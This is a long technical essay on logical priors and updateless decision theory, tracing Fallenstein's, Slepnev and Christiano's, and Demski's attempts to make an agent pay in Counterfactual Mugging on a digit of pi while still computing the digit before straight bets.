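Fallenstein's decision algorithm takes two lists. One list gives the outputs that the agent may produce for each input. The other gives the physical situations the agent might be in. Each situation has an ordinary probability p, a program U that simulates the situation and returns the agent's utility, and a list of the values that U might return. U can call the agent's own program, which lets it include predictors such as Omega. When the agent receives an input, it does the following:

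1. It lists every possible policy m.
2. If the prior gives probability 0 to "the agent follows m" for some policy m, the agent immediately follows m.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the expected utility of each policy:

   EU(m) = Σ p × u × P(U returns u | the agent follows m),

   where the sum runs over all the situations and all the values u that U might return.
4. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility, and breaks ties alphabetically.

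Fallenstein calls step 2 playing "chicken with the universe". It is there because calculating the conditional probability in step 3 involves dividing by the probability that the agent follows m. If the agent could prove in advance that it wouldn't follow m, the divisor would be 0 and the expected utility of m would be undefined.

Step 2 guarantees that every policy has a positive probability. Suppose some policy m had probability 0. The agent would then follow m, so "the agent follows m" would be true. But one of the worlds in the model gives every sentence its actual truth value, and no theorem of PA can rule it out, because PA proves only true sentences. "The agent follows m" would be true in that world, so its probability would be above 0, which contradicts the assumption. The agent therefore never has to act on step 2.

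Fallenstein also assumes that PA can prove, well before the cutoff, that each program U will finish and return one of the listed values. Then U returns exactly one of these values in every remaining world, so the probabilities in step 3 add up to 1 for each situation, which separate coin tosses can't guarantee.

We can describe Counterfactual Mugging as a single situation with p = 1. U computes the parity of digit N, calls the agent's program to check whether it pays when asked, and returns the payoff. Omega's rules have short proofs, but E has a long one. If the cutoff falls between these lengths, some worlds with an odd digit remain, and an agent that pays gets $10,000 in all of them. The agent then pays whenever q, the probability of an odd digit given that it pays, is above 1/101. So this model connects acts with payoffs even in a case that PA can rule out.

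In the straight bet, the agent can choose to compute the digit first only if its outputs include programs, as in Slepnev's UDT1.5. There must also be an early theorem that the program for finding digit N works correctly.

### Keeping the builder's cutoff

A successor with more computing power would naturally raise K and use more theorems. But once K includes the proof of E, every world with an odd digit is ruled out, so the successor's q drops to 0 and it refuses to pay. To get a successor that pays, the builder has to fix K in the successor's code. The successor can still prove any number of theorems and use them to carry out its policy, but it has to choose the policy using only the theorems before the builder's cutoff.

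The cutoff is also only a rough measure of what the builder knows. Fallenstein's K would be much too large for this game. If we list PA's theorems in order of proof length, the theorem stating the parity of any digit whose position we could write out in ordinary notation comes before her cutoff. A smaller K would leave the parity of some digits unsettled, but it would still include theorems with short proofs that the builder has never found. Slepnev's rule about shorter proofs had the same weakness.

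One reader of Fallenstein's proposal suggested avoiding its two numbers by choosing a random sentence y, favouring short ones, and defining the probability of x as the chance that PA, x and y are consistent together, given that PA and y are. This probability is 1 if PA proves x, because adding x changes nothing, and 0 if PA disproves x, because the combination is never consistent. The definition needs no cutoff, but it leaves no uncertainty about digit N.

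Another reader doubted that the prior had to include PA, since an agent could start from a much weaker theory and learn the structure of PA by watching calculations. That might work for an agent that updates on what it learns. But an updateless successor would still choose its policy using the weights it had before learning anything, so the weaker theory would need enough arithmetic to connect digit N with the payoffs.

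In the comments on her proposal, Fallenstein said that she wouldn't use equal weights for Counterfactual Mugging. She would keep her definition of the worlds but specify nothing about the prior over them except "the obvious assumption about high digits of pi". She later added that the problem still wasn't the easiest to formalize. If the assumption is that a far digit is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent's policy, then q is one half and paying is worth $4,950 again. But the one half comes from the assumption, and the model gives the builder no method for finding a prior that satisfies it.

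## Why did the first two attempts at a new prior fail?

In September 2013 Slepnev took the problem to a week-long workshop in Berkeley on the foundations of decision theory, run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). The eleven participants included Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. MIRI's *Research Workshops* reports that they made some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which credits most of the ideas to him and Christiano, describes three attempts to construct a logical prior, two of which he abandoned.

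Both attempts started from the suggestion that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over theories that the builder doesn't yet know to be inconsistent. PA plus "digit N is odd" and PA plus "digit N is even" are two such theories. If the builder could give them equal weight, the successor would inherit a q of one half. Each theory would also include the rest of arithmetic, so Omega's rules would still connect the digit to the money. But one of these theories is inconsistent, and so is PA plus "1 = 2", which the builder has no use for. So a construction has to include some inconsistent theories and exclude others.

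### Adding axioms one at a time

Fallenstein and Christiano had already found a way to spread probability over all the consistent theories. Their process starts with an empty theory T, which has weight 1, and goes through every possible axiom A in turn:

1. If T already proves A or proves not-A, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, choose at random between T + A and T + not-A, and carry on from there.

If the random choice is a fair coin toss, every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has a positive probability. When the theory's last axiom is the m-th sentence on the list, at most m tosses have to come out right, so the probability is at least 2^−m.

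PA itself needs a variant of the process, because it has infinitely many axioms and no finite number of them implies the rest. The coin would have to land the right way infinitely often, which has probability 0. Slepnev leaves the variant as an exercise. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* shows one way to make a similar change to Demski's prior. It draws random programs that print sentences instead of drawing the sentences themselves, and one finite program can print all of PA's axioms.

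The process can't get stuck. If T + A and T + not-A both led to contradictions, T would prove both not-A and A, so T would already be inconsistent. The process never reaches an inconsistent theory.

Its probabilities are also consistent from one step to the next. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, which explains a paper by Christiano and others, describes a similar way of building theories at random. At every stage, a sentence's probability equals the average of its possible values at the next stage. For example, a sentence with probability 0.3 given T might go to 0.1 if the process adds A and to 0.5 if it adds not-A. These average 0.3, so later stages never show that an earlier probability was wrong.

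But this is no better for the builder's purposes than the priors of 2012, because it also rules out an odd digit N once T contains enough arithmetic.

### Checking only for short contradictions

At the workshop, Slepnev and Christiano tried to keep the process but weaken the test to local consistency, which requires only that a theory have no short proof of a contradiction. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines. PA plus "1 = 2" fails at once, but PA plus "digit N is odd" passes, because refuting it takes about as many lines as calculating the digit, which is more than 100.

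But now the process can get stuck. Suppose T + A has a refutation of 60 lines, and so does T + not-A. The first gives a proof of not-A from T in about 60 lines, and the second gives an equally long proof of A. Joining them refutes T in about 120 lines. If T has no shorter refutation, then:

| Theory | Shortest refutation | Passes the 100-line test? |
|---|---|---|
| T | About 120 lines | Yes |
| T + A | 60 lines | No |
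| T + not-A | 60 lines | No |

The process has accepted T and can't add either A or its negation. Raising the limit to 1,000 lines doesn't solve the problem, since another theory may have two refutations of 600 lines each.

One could go back and adjust the probabilities once a theory turns out to be a dead end. Suppose the dead-end theory T had weight 0.2, and the theories containing some sentence φ, including T, had total weight 0.5. Deleting T and scaling up the rest lowers the probability of φ to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A later dead end might raise it again. In the original process, the possible changes balance out in expectation, but these corrections come as surprises and may never end. Slepnev thought it would be hard to guarantee that each sentence's probability converges rather than oscillates, so they abandoned the idea.

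He didn't work out an example of this. A discussion the following year, under *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, came close to one. That post uses a version of Fallenstein's 2012 prior in which a fair coin decides whether each sentence is true, and we then discard every outcome that contains a contradiction of length D or less. It leaves open whether the probabilities approach a limit as D grows.

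One reader argued that they don't. Take a sentence X with probability one half, and a sentence Y that hasn't yet appeared in any contradiction. Y and "Y implies X" each have their own coin. In a quarter of the outcomes where X is false, both coins say "true", which is a contradiction. Removing these outcomes cuts the weight of the cases where X is false from 1/2 to 3/8, so

P(X) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/8) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

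We can then take a new sentence Z and remove the outcomes where Z, "Z implies not-X" and X are all true. This shrinks the cases where X is true to 3/8 as well, and P(X) returns to one half. There is always another new Y and Z, however far the process has gone, so these jumps never get smaller.

Another reader doubted the conclusion. If no axiom involves X, every contradiction that counts against X has a mirror image of about the same length that counts against not-X. Removing all contradictions of the same length together would then leave P(X) near one half. This seems right for such an X, and it shows that whether a limit exists can depend on the order of the corrections. Nobody in the thread proved the general case either way.

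Oscillation would matter to an agent that has to act at a particular stage. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if X is false and offers a prize of $80 if X is true. Paying is worthwhile only if P(X) exceeds 100/180, or about 0.556. The agent would pay when P(X) is 4/7 and refuse when it is 1/2, and it could keep changing its mind as long as it kept looking for contradictions.

A third participant proposed a process to guarantee a limit. It assigns a truth value to each sentence in order by coin toss, and after each toss it searches for contradictions up to a certain length, which grows over time. When it finds one, it reverses the truth value of the latest sentence involved and searches again. Each sentence then changes only finitely many times. But the theories produced in the limit are all consistent, so if they include PA, digit N is even in every one of them.

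Slepnev's process has the same defect even with a fixed limit of 100 lines. Take any refutation of PA plus "digit N is odd", perhaps a million lines long. The process goes through all sentences, so it eventually has to accept or reject each line of this refutation. If it accepts them all, it has accepted a contradiction. If it rejects some, consider the earliest line it rejects. That line is either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, all of which the process has accepted, so a few lines are enough to show that rejecting it was a contradiction. Whatever the process chooses, then, a theory with an odd digit N ends up failing the 100-line test. Its dead ends are the very theories that the builder wanted to include, and correcting the probabilities would only redistribute their weight. (The argument relies on counting lines. If the limit is on the number of symbols, a contradiction among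 very long sentences could escape the test.)

So the test can't protect an odd digit N in a theory that contains every sentence or its negation. A prior could avoid this by considering fewer sentences, as Christiano did when he returned to the subject. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced his algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences, and described the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* summarizes the method, which chooses a limited set of sentences and imposes only conditions that a program can check quickly between pairs of them, such as giving φ and "not not φ" the same probability. It then looks for the probabilities that satisfy these conditions and stay as close as possible to a starting assignment that favours short sentences. Because it assigns all the probabilities together, it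 can't get stuck partway through the list.

### Grading theories by how nearly consistent they are

In the second attempt, Slepnev and Christiano stopped requiring theories to pass every test. They considered only complete theories, which contain either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ, but they allowed these theories to be inconsistent. A complete theory has to satisfy many local constraints. For instance, if it contains φ and "φ implies ψ", it should also contain ψ. They imagined drawing one constraint at random, and defined two quantities:

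- The quality of a theory is the probability that it satisfies the constraint drawn.
- The quality of a sentence is the quality of the best theory that contains it.

As long as every constraint has some chance of being drawn, only consistent theories have a quality of 1. A theory that contains PA and an odd digit N must break at least one constraint, but it can break one that is very unlikely to be drawn. If the chance of drawing that constraint is one in a thousand, and the theory satisfies all the others, its quality is 0.999. Every complete theory has a quality, so there are no dead ends.

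These grades aren't probabilities. Given PA, "digit N is even" has quality 1 and "digit N is odd" has quality 0.999, which add up to almost 2. Slepnev wanted to use them to answer Omega's question about what would happen if the digit were different. He defined "A counterfactually implies B" to mean that

quality(A and B) = quality(A).

The idea is that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B. If adding B makes the theory break more constraints, its quality drops and the implication fails.

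To see how this might work for digit N, suppose that the successor pays when asked, and that Omega's program calculates the digit and acts on the result. If the digit is actually even, a theory in which it is odd must violate a constraint somewhere. Suppose that either of two violations would carry only a small penalty. The first is in one step of the calculation, so the program returns "odd" and Omega hands over $10,000. The second is in the constraint that links the program's result to the sentence "digit N is odd". This leaves the calculation unchanged, so the program still returns "even" and the successor loses $100.

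| Chance of drawing the calculation step | Chance of drawing the link | Quality of an odd digit | What an odd digit counterfactually implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.999 | The successor gains $10,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.999 | The successor loses $100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | Both |

The top row gives the answer the builder wants, but whether we get it depends on the probability we assign to each constraint, which the definition doesn't specify. In the bottom row the two options tie, so two incompatible outcomes both satisfy the definition.

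Better chances for the constraints could break that tie. Slepnev's own counterexample is worse, because changing the chances can't help. It concerns Con(PA), the sentence that PA is consistent:

1. PA is consistent, so its quality is 1.
2. PA + Con(PA) is also consistent, so its quality is 1, and PA counterfactually implies Con(PA).
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent too, so its quality is 1, and PA counterfactually implies not-Con(PA).

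The same holds for every other sentence that PA neither proves nor disproves. Consistent theories satisfy all the constraints, so they tie whatever chances we choose. As Slepnev says, this doesn't match our intuitions about logical counterfactuals. It also breaks ordinary reasoning, because we can't combine the two conclusions. A theory containing PA, Con(PA) and not-Con(PA) would be inconsistent and have a quality below 1.

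The definition fails because it asks only whether some best theory contains B. A natural repair, in the spirit of Stalnaker and Lewis, is to ask whether all of them do, and so to require that

quality(A and not-B) < quality(A).

Under the repaired definition, PA counterfactually implies neither Con(PA) nor its negation, which removes the conflict. But an agent choosing between acts often also needs to know how much weight to give each case. The agent in the counterexample about proof length, for instance, chooses between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble on PA's consistency. The repaired definition doesn't provide these weights, so the agent can't use it to value the gamble.

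According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the original process of Fallenstein and Christiano gives PA + Con(PA) a well-behaved probability given PA, with the rest going to PA + not-Con(PA). Quality loses this information because it depends only on the best theory, not on how much weight each side has. The builder needs weights that add up to 1 over the possible payoffs, as in the original process, but that still exist when the theory is inconsistent. Slepnev next tried to get them from the lengths of proofs.

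## Does sampling proofs from inconsistent theories give a usable prior?

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* calls its third attempt successful in the section heading. Slepnev and Christiano assign weights to theories such as PA + E and PA + not-E, sample proofs from them at random, and use these to estimate how likely each payoff is if the successor behaves in a certain way. This produces a successor that pays Omega and still computes the digit for a straight bet, provided someone supplies the weights and the relevant proofs in the two theories are about the same length.

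### Proofs about acts the agent doesn't take

The method grew out of a difficulty with updateless agents that decide by searching for proofs. In Slepnev's model, a program A() returns an act, and a program U() contains the agent and returns the agent's utility. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes the agent as looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". Once it has a proof for every act, it takes the act with the highest u.

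But the agent takes only one act. If PA proves that the agent won't take some other act, then PA also proves that this act would yield 5, 1,000 or any other amount, because a false premise implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein give a simple example, in which High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and a program always outputs "Low". PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that Med would pay 3, and a proof search for the program's best option may recommend Med.

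Slepnev calls some of these proofs natural and others spurious. A natural proof follows the rules of the world from the act to the payoff. A spurious proof simulates the agent, shows that it doesn't take the act, and then derives an arbitrary payoff from the contradiction with the assumption that it does.

Spurious proofs can also cause the bad choice that they depend on. Suppose one act is worth 5 and the other is worth 10. Benson-Tilsen's argument then runs roughly as follows:

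1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Then PA also proves that it doesn't take the 10.
2. So PA proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".
3. If the agent finds this proof before the natural one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. PA can follow these steps, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5".
5. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", it proves φ itself. So PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

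The third step requires the agent to know a lot about the order of its own search. Nesov's remedy, which Fallenstein later put into her algorithm, was the "chicken" rule that the agent immediately takes any act it can prove it won't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for agents of this simple kind, only a search order that works like Nesov's rule guarantees the best act. Still, the rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen warns that it doesn't extend easily to agents that use probabilities.

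Slepnev and Christiano instead looked for a way to give the shorter proof more weight, because a spurious proof has to simulate the whole agent and so should usually be longer than the natural one.

### Drawing proofs at random

Making the probability of each implication depend only on the length of its own proof doesn't work. In a complicated world all the relevant proofs may be long, and then every payoff gets a tiny probability. It works better to compare the rivals with each other. If P(L) is the weight of a proof of length L, and exactly one of several payoffs can occur, the first payoff gets the probability

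P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …).

For example, write proofs as strings of bits and give a proof of length L the weight 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves its weight. Two rival proofs of lengths 10 and 14 have weights in the ratio 16 to 1, and their payoffs get probabilities of 16/17 and 1/17. (Real proofs are much longer, but lengths of 1,010 and 1,014 would give the same result.)

This looked to Slepnev like an application of Bayes' theorem, and he found a random process for which it is one:

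1. Write down a random proof in PA, with shorter proofs more likely. Tossing a fair coin for each bit gives the weights above.
2. If the proof is invalid, throw it away.
3. If it proves a sentence of the form "X implies Y", treat it as an arrow from X to Y.
4. To find P(U() = u | A() = a), look only at arrows that start at "A() = a" and end at some statement about the value of U(). The probability is the share of these arrows that end at "U() = u".

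For each act, the probabilities of the payoffs add up to 1. For the act the agent takes, the actual payoff gets all the probability, since PA proves only true sentences. For the other acts, natural and spurious proofs compete. Slepnev compares this to how people think about an unproved statement. They expect a certain method to yield a proof, try the obvious methods without success, and lower the probability they assign to the statement.

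The process also avoids the division by zero that the chicken rule prevented in Fallenstein's algorithm. "If A() = a, then U() = u" has a proof for some u even when the agent never takes action a, so there are always implications to count.

Dividing by the total weight is essential here. *Counterfactual Induction*, which later used proof length to assign values to sentences in general, has an example with four events, exactly one of which happens. Its rules allow every group of one, two or three of these events to have a value of about one half. The probabilities of the four groups of three should add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of them, but their values add up to only about 2. Slepnev's definition avoids this problem because it compares only the individual payoffs of one act.

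The assumption that spurious proofs are longer is much less safe. Slepnev had constructed a case against it the year before the workshop, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Act 1 is worth 5 and any other act is worth 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to design a search program that gives the agent a valid proof that no act is worth more than 5, so the agent takes act 1. If the world performs a long calculation before it returns the 10, the natural proof has to follow that calculation but the spurious proof can ignore it, so the spurious proof may be much shorter.

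*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that is even worse for length weights, in which an agent searches for proofs up to some length n. The length of the misleading proof that its better option yields 0 grows only in proportion to log n, but any proof of the right answer, 10, is longer than n. When n is large, sampling proofs with length weights would make the option look almost certainly worthless.

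### What an inconsistent theory can still contribute

The same process works in PA + not-E. This theory proves every sentence, but some sentences have much shorter proofs than others. For example, "if the successor pays when asked, it gains $10,000" has a short proof. One axiom states that digit N is odd, and Omega's rules then give the prize to a successor that pays. The proof needs only this axiom, the rules and a short analysis of the successor's code.

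PA + not-E also proves "if the successor pays when asked, it loses $100", but only through the long calculation of digit N, as under Slepnev's earlier rule about shorter proofs. Suppose the natural proof is 1,000 bits long and this one is 1,000,000 bits long. The process then draws the long proof 2^999,000 times less often. (The exact probabilities also depend on how many other proofs each conclusion has, including padded versions of the same proof.) So a random proof from this theory will almost never use its inconsistency.

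This works because deriving the contradiction takes a long proof. PA + "1 = 2" can be refuted in a few lines, so "the successor gains $10,000" and "the successor gains a million dollars" have proofs of nearly the same length, and the sampled proofs carry almost no information. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* makes a similar observation about its own measure. A mathematician can say a fair amount about how mathematics would look if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but very little if some elementary fact were false.

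The main advantage of this prior over those of 2012 is that the builder doesn't have to stop the successor from thinking. Demski's approximation loses its uncertainty about digit N as it searches longer, and Fallenstein's model keeps that uncertainty only if the successor ignores every theorem after a cutoff. Here, the length of each proof permanently fixes its weight. The successor may refute PA + not-E on its first day, but the refutation is still one very long proof with a very small weight. More computing power only improves the successor's estimate of the same probabilities.

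Slepnev adds that a finite sample of proofs is enough to estimate these probabilities to any precision, so a decision algorithm is easy to write. But it would be far too slow to run. If the shortest relevant proof has 1,000 bits, it would take roughly 2^1,000 draws on average to sample that proof once.

### Searching for a program to run

An agent that gives equal weight to the two theories will still blindly accept a straight bet on digit N, unless it can choose a program instead of an output. Slepnev took the idea of choosing a program from UDT2, which Dai proposed in January 2011 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

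Dai was working on a different problem, in which two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One agent has 10^100 steps of computation and the other has vastly more. While the faster agent works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate the slower one, learn its move, and then defect. As with digit N, an agent can prevent a good outcome by calculating something before it decides.

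Dai's remedy was to let each agent choose a program to become. In this game, both could become a program that cooperates only if both original agents make the same switch within a time limit. Even if the faster agent has already simulated the slower one, it does better by switching too. UDT2 chooses both a program and how long to think before becoming it. When Dai reposted the idea, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

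UDT1.5 keeps the choice of a program. It needs a program U() that returns the agent's utility, and a probability distribution over theories T₁, T₂ and so on, which may be incomplete and inconsistent. The agent's program A() then does the following:

1. For each program B and payoff u, it estimates P(U() = u | A runs B). This is the probability that a random valid proof, drawn from a randomly chosen theory, proves "if A runs B, then U() = u", given that it proves "if A runs B, then U() = something".
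2. It looks for a program B that approximately maximizes the expected utility,

   Σ u × P(U() = u | A runs B).

3. It runs B and returns the result.

If A receives an input, such as a message from Omega, it passes the input to B, so choosing a program includes choosing a policy.

Consider a program that hands over $100 if Omega asks, but reacts to a straight bet by computing digit N and accepting only if it is odd. These are the payoffs that the short proofs give:

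| | In PA + E | In PA + not-E |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's game | The successor pays: −$100 | Omega predicts payment: +$10,000 |
| Straight bet | The calculation returns "even", the successor declines: $0 | The calculation returns "odd", the successor accepts: +$200 |

The bottom right entry is correct even though the calculation really returns "even", because PA can prove in general that the program for computing digits is correct. Together with the axiom that digit N is odd, this implies that the calculation returns "odd", without anyone running it. PA + not-E also proves that the calculation returns "even", but that proof goes through every step and is far longer. The short proofs therefore preserve the link the builder needs between the digit and the successor's arithmetic.

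If each column has a weight of one half, the program is worth $4,950 in Omega's game and $100 in the straight bet, and no other program does better in either, so the successor runs it. The successor pays when Omega asks. When someone offers the straight bet, it computes the digit, gets "even", and declines.

Slepnev thinks that UDT1.5 gives the same answers as the earlier proof-searching versions of UDT if the agent cares about only one consistent theory, such as PA.

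### When one theory has longer proofs

The figure of $4,950 depends on the two theories keeping their equal weights, but the formula in UDT1.5 doesn't guarantee this. It draws a theory and a proof, and keeps the draw only if the proof is about the payoff of the program under consideration. If such proofs are longer in PA + not-E, it rejects more draws from that theory, so most of the draws it keeps come from PA + E.

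Slepnev's notes don't include a numerical example, so the following calculation isn't theirs. Suppose the agent draws each theory with probability one half, and a single main proof in each theory supplies nearly all the weight for the program that pays. Let this proof have length L in PA + E and length L + g in PA + not-E. The probability of winning the $10,000 is then

½ × 2^(−L−g) / (½ × 2^(−L) + ½ × 2^(−L−g)) = 1/(2^g + 1).

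| Extra length g of the proof in PA + not-E | Probability of the prize | Value of paying | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pays |
| 4 bits | 1/17 | about $494 | Pays |
| 6 bits | 1/65 | about $55 | Pays |
| 7 bits | 1/129 | about −$22 | Refuses |

At seven bits the probability has fallen below the threshold of 1/101, even though the builder gave the two theories exactly equal weight.

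Seven bits is a very small difference. In binary, 10,000 has 14 digits and 100 has 7. If the two main proofs were identical except that one writes out the prize once where the other writes out the payment, that alone would make the successor refuse. If U() instead returned short labels of equal length for the payoffs, and the agent looked up their values afterwards, the successor would pay. Its decision would therefore depend on how the payoffs are written, which has nothing to do with the builder's reasons for wanting it to pay.

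If the proof in PA + not-E were instead the shorter one by four bits, the successor would assign the prize a probability of 16/17. It would then hand over $100 for a $10 prize, expecting to gain about $3.50, even though the builder values that deal at −$45.

Straight bets aren't safe either, because the distortion can differ from one program to another. Suppose the two main proofs about accepting blindly are equally long, so that accepting is worth its usual $50. Suppose also that, for the program that computes the digit first, the proof that it wins $200 is two bits longer than the proof that it wins nothing. That program then has a 1/5 probability of winning and is worth $40, so the successor accepts blindly and loses $100.

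A small change to the formula would remove this particular fault. The agent can work out the probabilities of the payoffs within each theory separately, and only then average them, using the weights that the builder chose:

P(U() = u | A runs B) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(U() = u | A runs B),

where wᵢ is the weight of theory Tᵢ and Pᵢ uses only proofs from that theory. In the example, PA + not-E now gives the prize a probability of nearly 1 however long its main proof is, and the average is one half. This isn't the definition in Slepnev's notes, though, and it doesn't help with a theory in which the spurious proof is shorter than the natural one.

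### What the builder still has to supply

Slepnev claims that UDT1.5 solves his version of Counterfactual Mugging "given a suitable prior". For one digit, the builder can write down two theories and give each a weight of one half. But the builder wanted a general method. To cover every combination of parities for twenty digits, it would need 2^20 theories. It would also have to decide which other inconsistent theories to include. Slepnev and Christiano had hoped to find a rule for this, but they abandoned both of their attempts. UDT1.5 makes good use of a logical prior, but it doesn't provide the weights.

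Its answers also depend on the proof system. Logicians usually treat two lists of axioms as the same theory if they prove the same theorems. Adding a frequently used theorem as an axiom therefore leaves the theory unchanged, but it shortens some proofs more than others. In the calculation above, a new axiom that saved three bits on the PA + not-E side alone would reduce the gap from seven bits to four, so a successor that had refused to pay would now pay.

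Slepnev chose the version number 1.5 because he did not want to use up a new major version on an idea that might be wrong. He was also unsure whether an agent should have separate distributions over possible universes and theories, or a single kind of uncertainty that covers both.

Demski took up the work in 2016 in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. He keeps the search for a program with a high expected value but replaces the workshop's prior, because he doesn't see that it has the properties he wants. One of these is that when the agent proves another theorem, its improved beliefs should match what the prior prescribes after that discovery. Random proofs with fixed weights offer no obvious way to achieve this, since finding a proof doesn't change the weights. Slepnev replied that he wasn't too attached to the workshop's prior and was very happy to see someone try to design a better one.

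## Have later priors over sentences done better?

Nobody has shown that any later prior produces a successor that both pays Omega and computes the digit before taking a straight bet. Demski's 2016 prior is the strongest candidate, because he designed it for an updateless agent facing a logical coin, but the way it learns from proofs is seriously flawed. Sam Eisenstat removed that flaw in 2018 but did not return to Omega's game. In the only later proposal that anyone has applied to the game in detail, the agent refuses to pay when the digit is even.

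### What a prior should do with a proof

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski wants a prior that leaves theorems uncertain but gives the agent reason to trust what it later learns. If the agent learns that someone has proved a sentence, ordinary conditioning on that news should give it the beliefs of a better-informed reasoner.

Demski states his condition in terms of partitions of truth, which are finite sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. The ten sentences "digit N is 0", "digit N is 1" and so on form one such set. A prior that doesn't account for the fact that these sentences exclude each other might give them probabilities that add up to 1.3. In what follows, □φ means "PA proves φ". A prior P has a naturalistic logical update if, for every partition of truth S, the probabilities P(s | □C) of the sentences s in S add up to 1, where C is the sentence asserting that S is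 a partition of truth. An ordinary theorem E is the case where E is the only member of S, so the condition requires P(E | □E) = 1.

Restricted to the cases in which PA proves E, the prior assigns each policy the same value as a reasoner who knows E would. If nothing outside those cases depends on what the successor does in them, the successor will act like an agent that has updated on E. The straight bet meets this condition, but Omega's game doesn't, because the prize in the odd case depends on what the successor does in the even case. So the same prior could, in principle, lead the successor to use the proof in the straight bet and ignore it in Omega's game.

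### The paradox of ignorance

Demski calls the update naturalistic because it doesn't matter where the proof comes from. If the agent knows that another computer runs the same logic as its internal theorem-prover, a result from either should change its beliefs in the same way. He favors this update mainly for reflective consistency, meaning that the agent would keep its way of learning from proofs after thinking it over. He also thinks the update solves a puzzle from the 2014 report in which Christiano suggested his algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences.

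*The Two-Update Problem Part 1* retells the puzzle. Two agents want to know whether every number has a property φ. Every number does, but PA can't prove that they all do. The agents share the same axioms and the same definition of probability, and each has a machine that can check φ for any given number but takes longer for larger numbers. One agent has much more computing power and has already proved that the small numbers have the property.

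Suppose both agents start by giving the law a probability of one half, and think that if it fails, each number has the property with probability one half. The weak agent runs the machine on the first ten numbers and gets ten positive results, which raise its probability for the law to 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. The strong agent already gives all ten results probability 1, so they don't change its probability for the law. That probability is still one half, unless the agent's own proofs raised it along the way, and the agent has to wait for the machine to check larger numbers.

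Demski and Garrabrant had found that none of the priors they tried treated a proof like ordinary evidence, because adding a theorem to the axioms gave different probabilities from conditioning on it. *The Two-Update Problem Part 2* cites Christiano's paradox as a reason to want a "naturalistic" update, in which learning from proofs is ordinary conditioning. With such an update, the strong agent would have learned from its own proofs what the weak agent learned from the machine.

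People disagree about whether this is a paradox. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that the strong agent is right to be less impressed, because it knows other reasons why the small cases hold, which leave less for the law to explain. A commenter replied that if each case has its own unrelated reason, the run of successes looks like a coincidence, and the law should gain support anyway. I think the reply works for Christiano's example, where the strong agent's only extra knowledge is a set of separate calculations.

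### Sampling theories that respect provability

Demski builds his prior as he did in 2012, by drawing random sentences and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is again the chance that the process eventually keeps it. In 2012 the test for contradictions was full logical consistency, which no program can check. The new test uses GLS, a logic of provability that analyses only words like "and", "or" and "not" and the phrase "PA proves", and treats everything else in a sentence as an unanalysed letter. A program can always decide whether a set of sentences is contradictory in GLS, so it can also compute the prior's probabilities to any accuracy.

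The calculation of digit N is invisible to GLS, so "digit N is odd" causes no contradiction and the process sometimes keeps it. But GLS does contain the rule that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. The following weights are an invented example of how such a prior might treat E:

| | PA proves E | PA doesn't prove E |
|---|---|---|
| E is true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E is false | 0 (GLS excludes it) | 0.5 |

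Here P(E) is 0.5 and P(□E), the probability that PA proves E, is only 0.2, although PA does prove E. But the probability of E given that a proof exists is P(E | □E) = 0.2/0.2 = 1.

The choice of logic matters because under a weaker logic called GL, news of a proof would leave the agent unsure of the digit. GL contains only what PA can prove about provability, and by Löb's theorem PA can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. GL therefore allows the case where PA proves E and E is false.

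Slepnev found conditioning on □E instead of E a bit suspicious. Demski answered that an updateless agent with this prior doesn't trust whatever its future self proves. If its designer had made it update directly on E, it would rewrite itself to stop doing so.

With the weights in the table, q is one half, and it stays there however many theorems the successor proves, because the successor keeps judging policies by the original prior. The builder wants this for Omega's game. But Omega's rules are also facts about programs, and GLS doesn't account for their internal structure either. Before handing the prior down, the builder would have to condition it on the theorems that connect the digit, the successor's code and the money, and each theorem might shift q. Demski keeps UDT1.5's search for a program, but he doesn't work through either game. He also says he hasn't shown that the agent acts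 like an updating one wherever impossible worlds play no part, which is the property he wanted.

He lists other gaps. A sentence should seem less likely after a long, failed attempt to prove it, but this prior doesn't account for failed attempts. One could add sentences of the form "there is a proof of length at most n", though he hadn't shown that the resulting prior would still be computable. Most importantly, he hadn't shown that the agent's beliefs converge to anything coherent as it learns more theorems.

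### Misleading an agent with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses the order in which such an agent sees proofs can push its beliefs up and down as far as they like without lying, so those beliefs need not settle.

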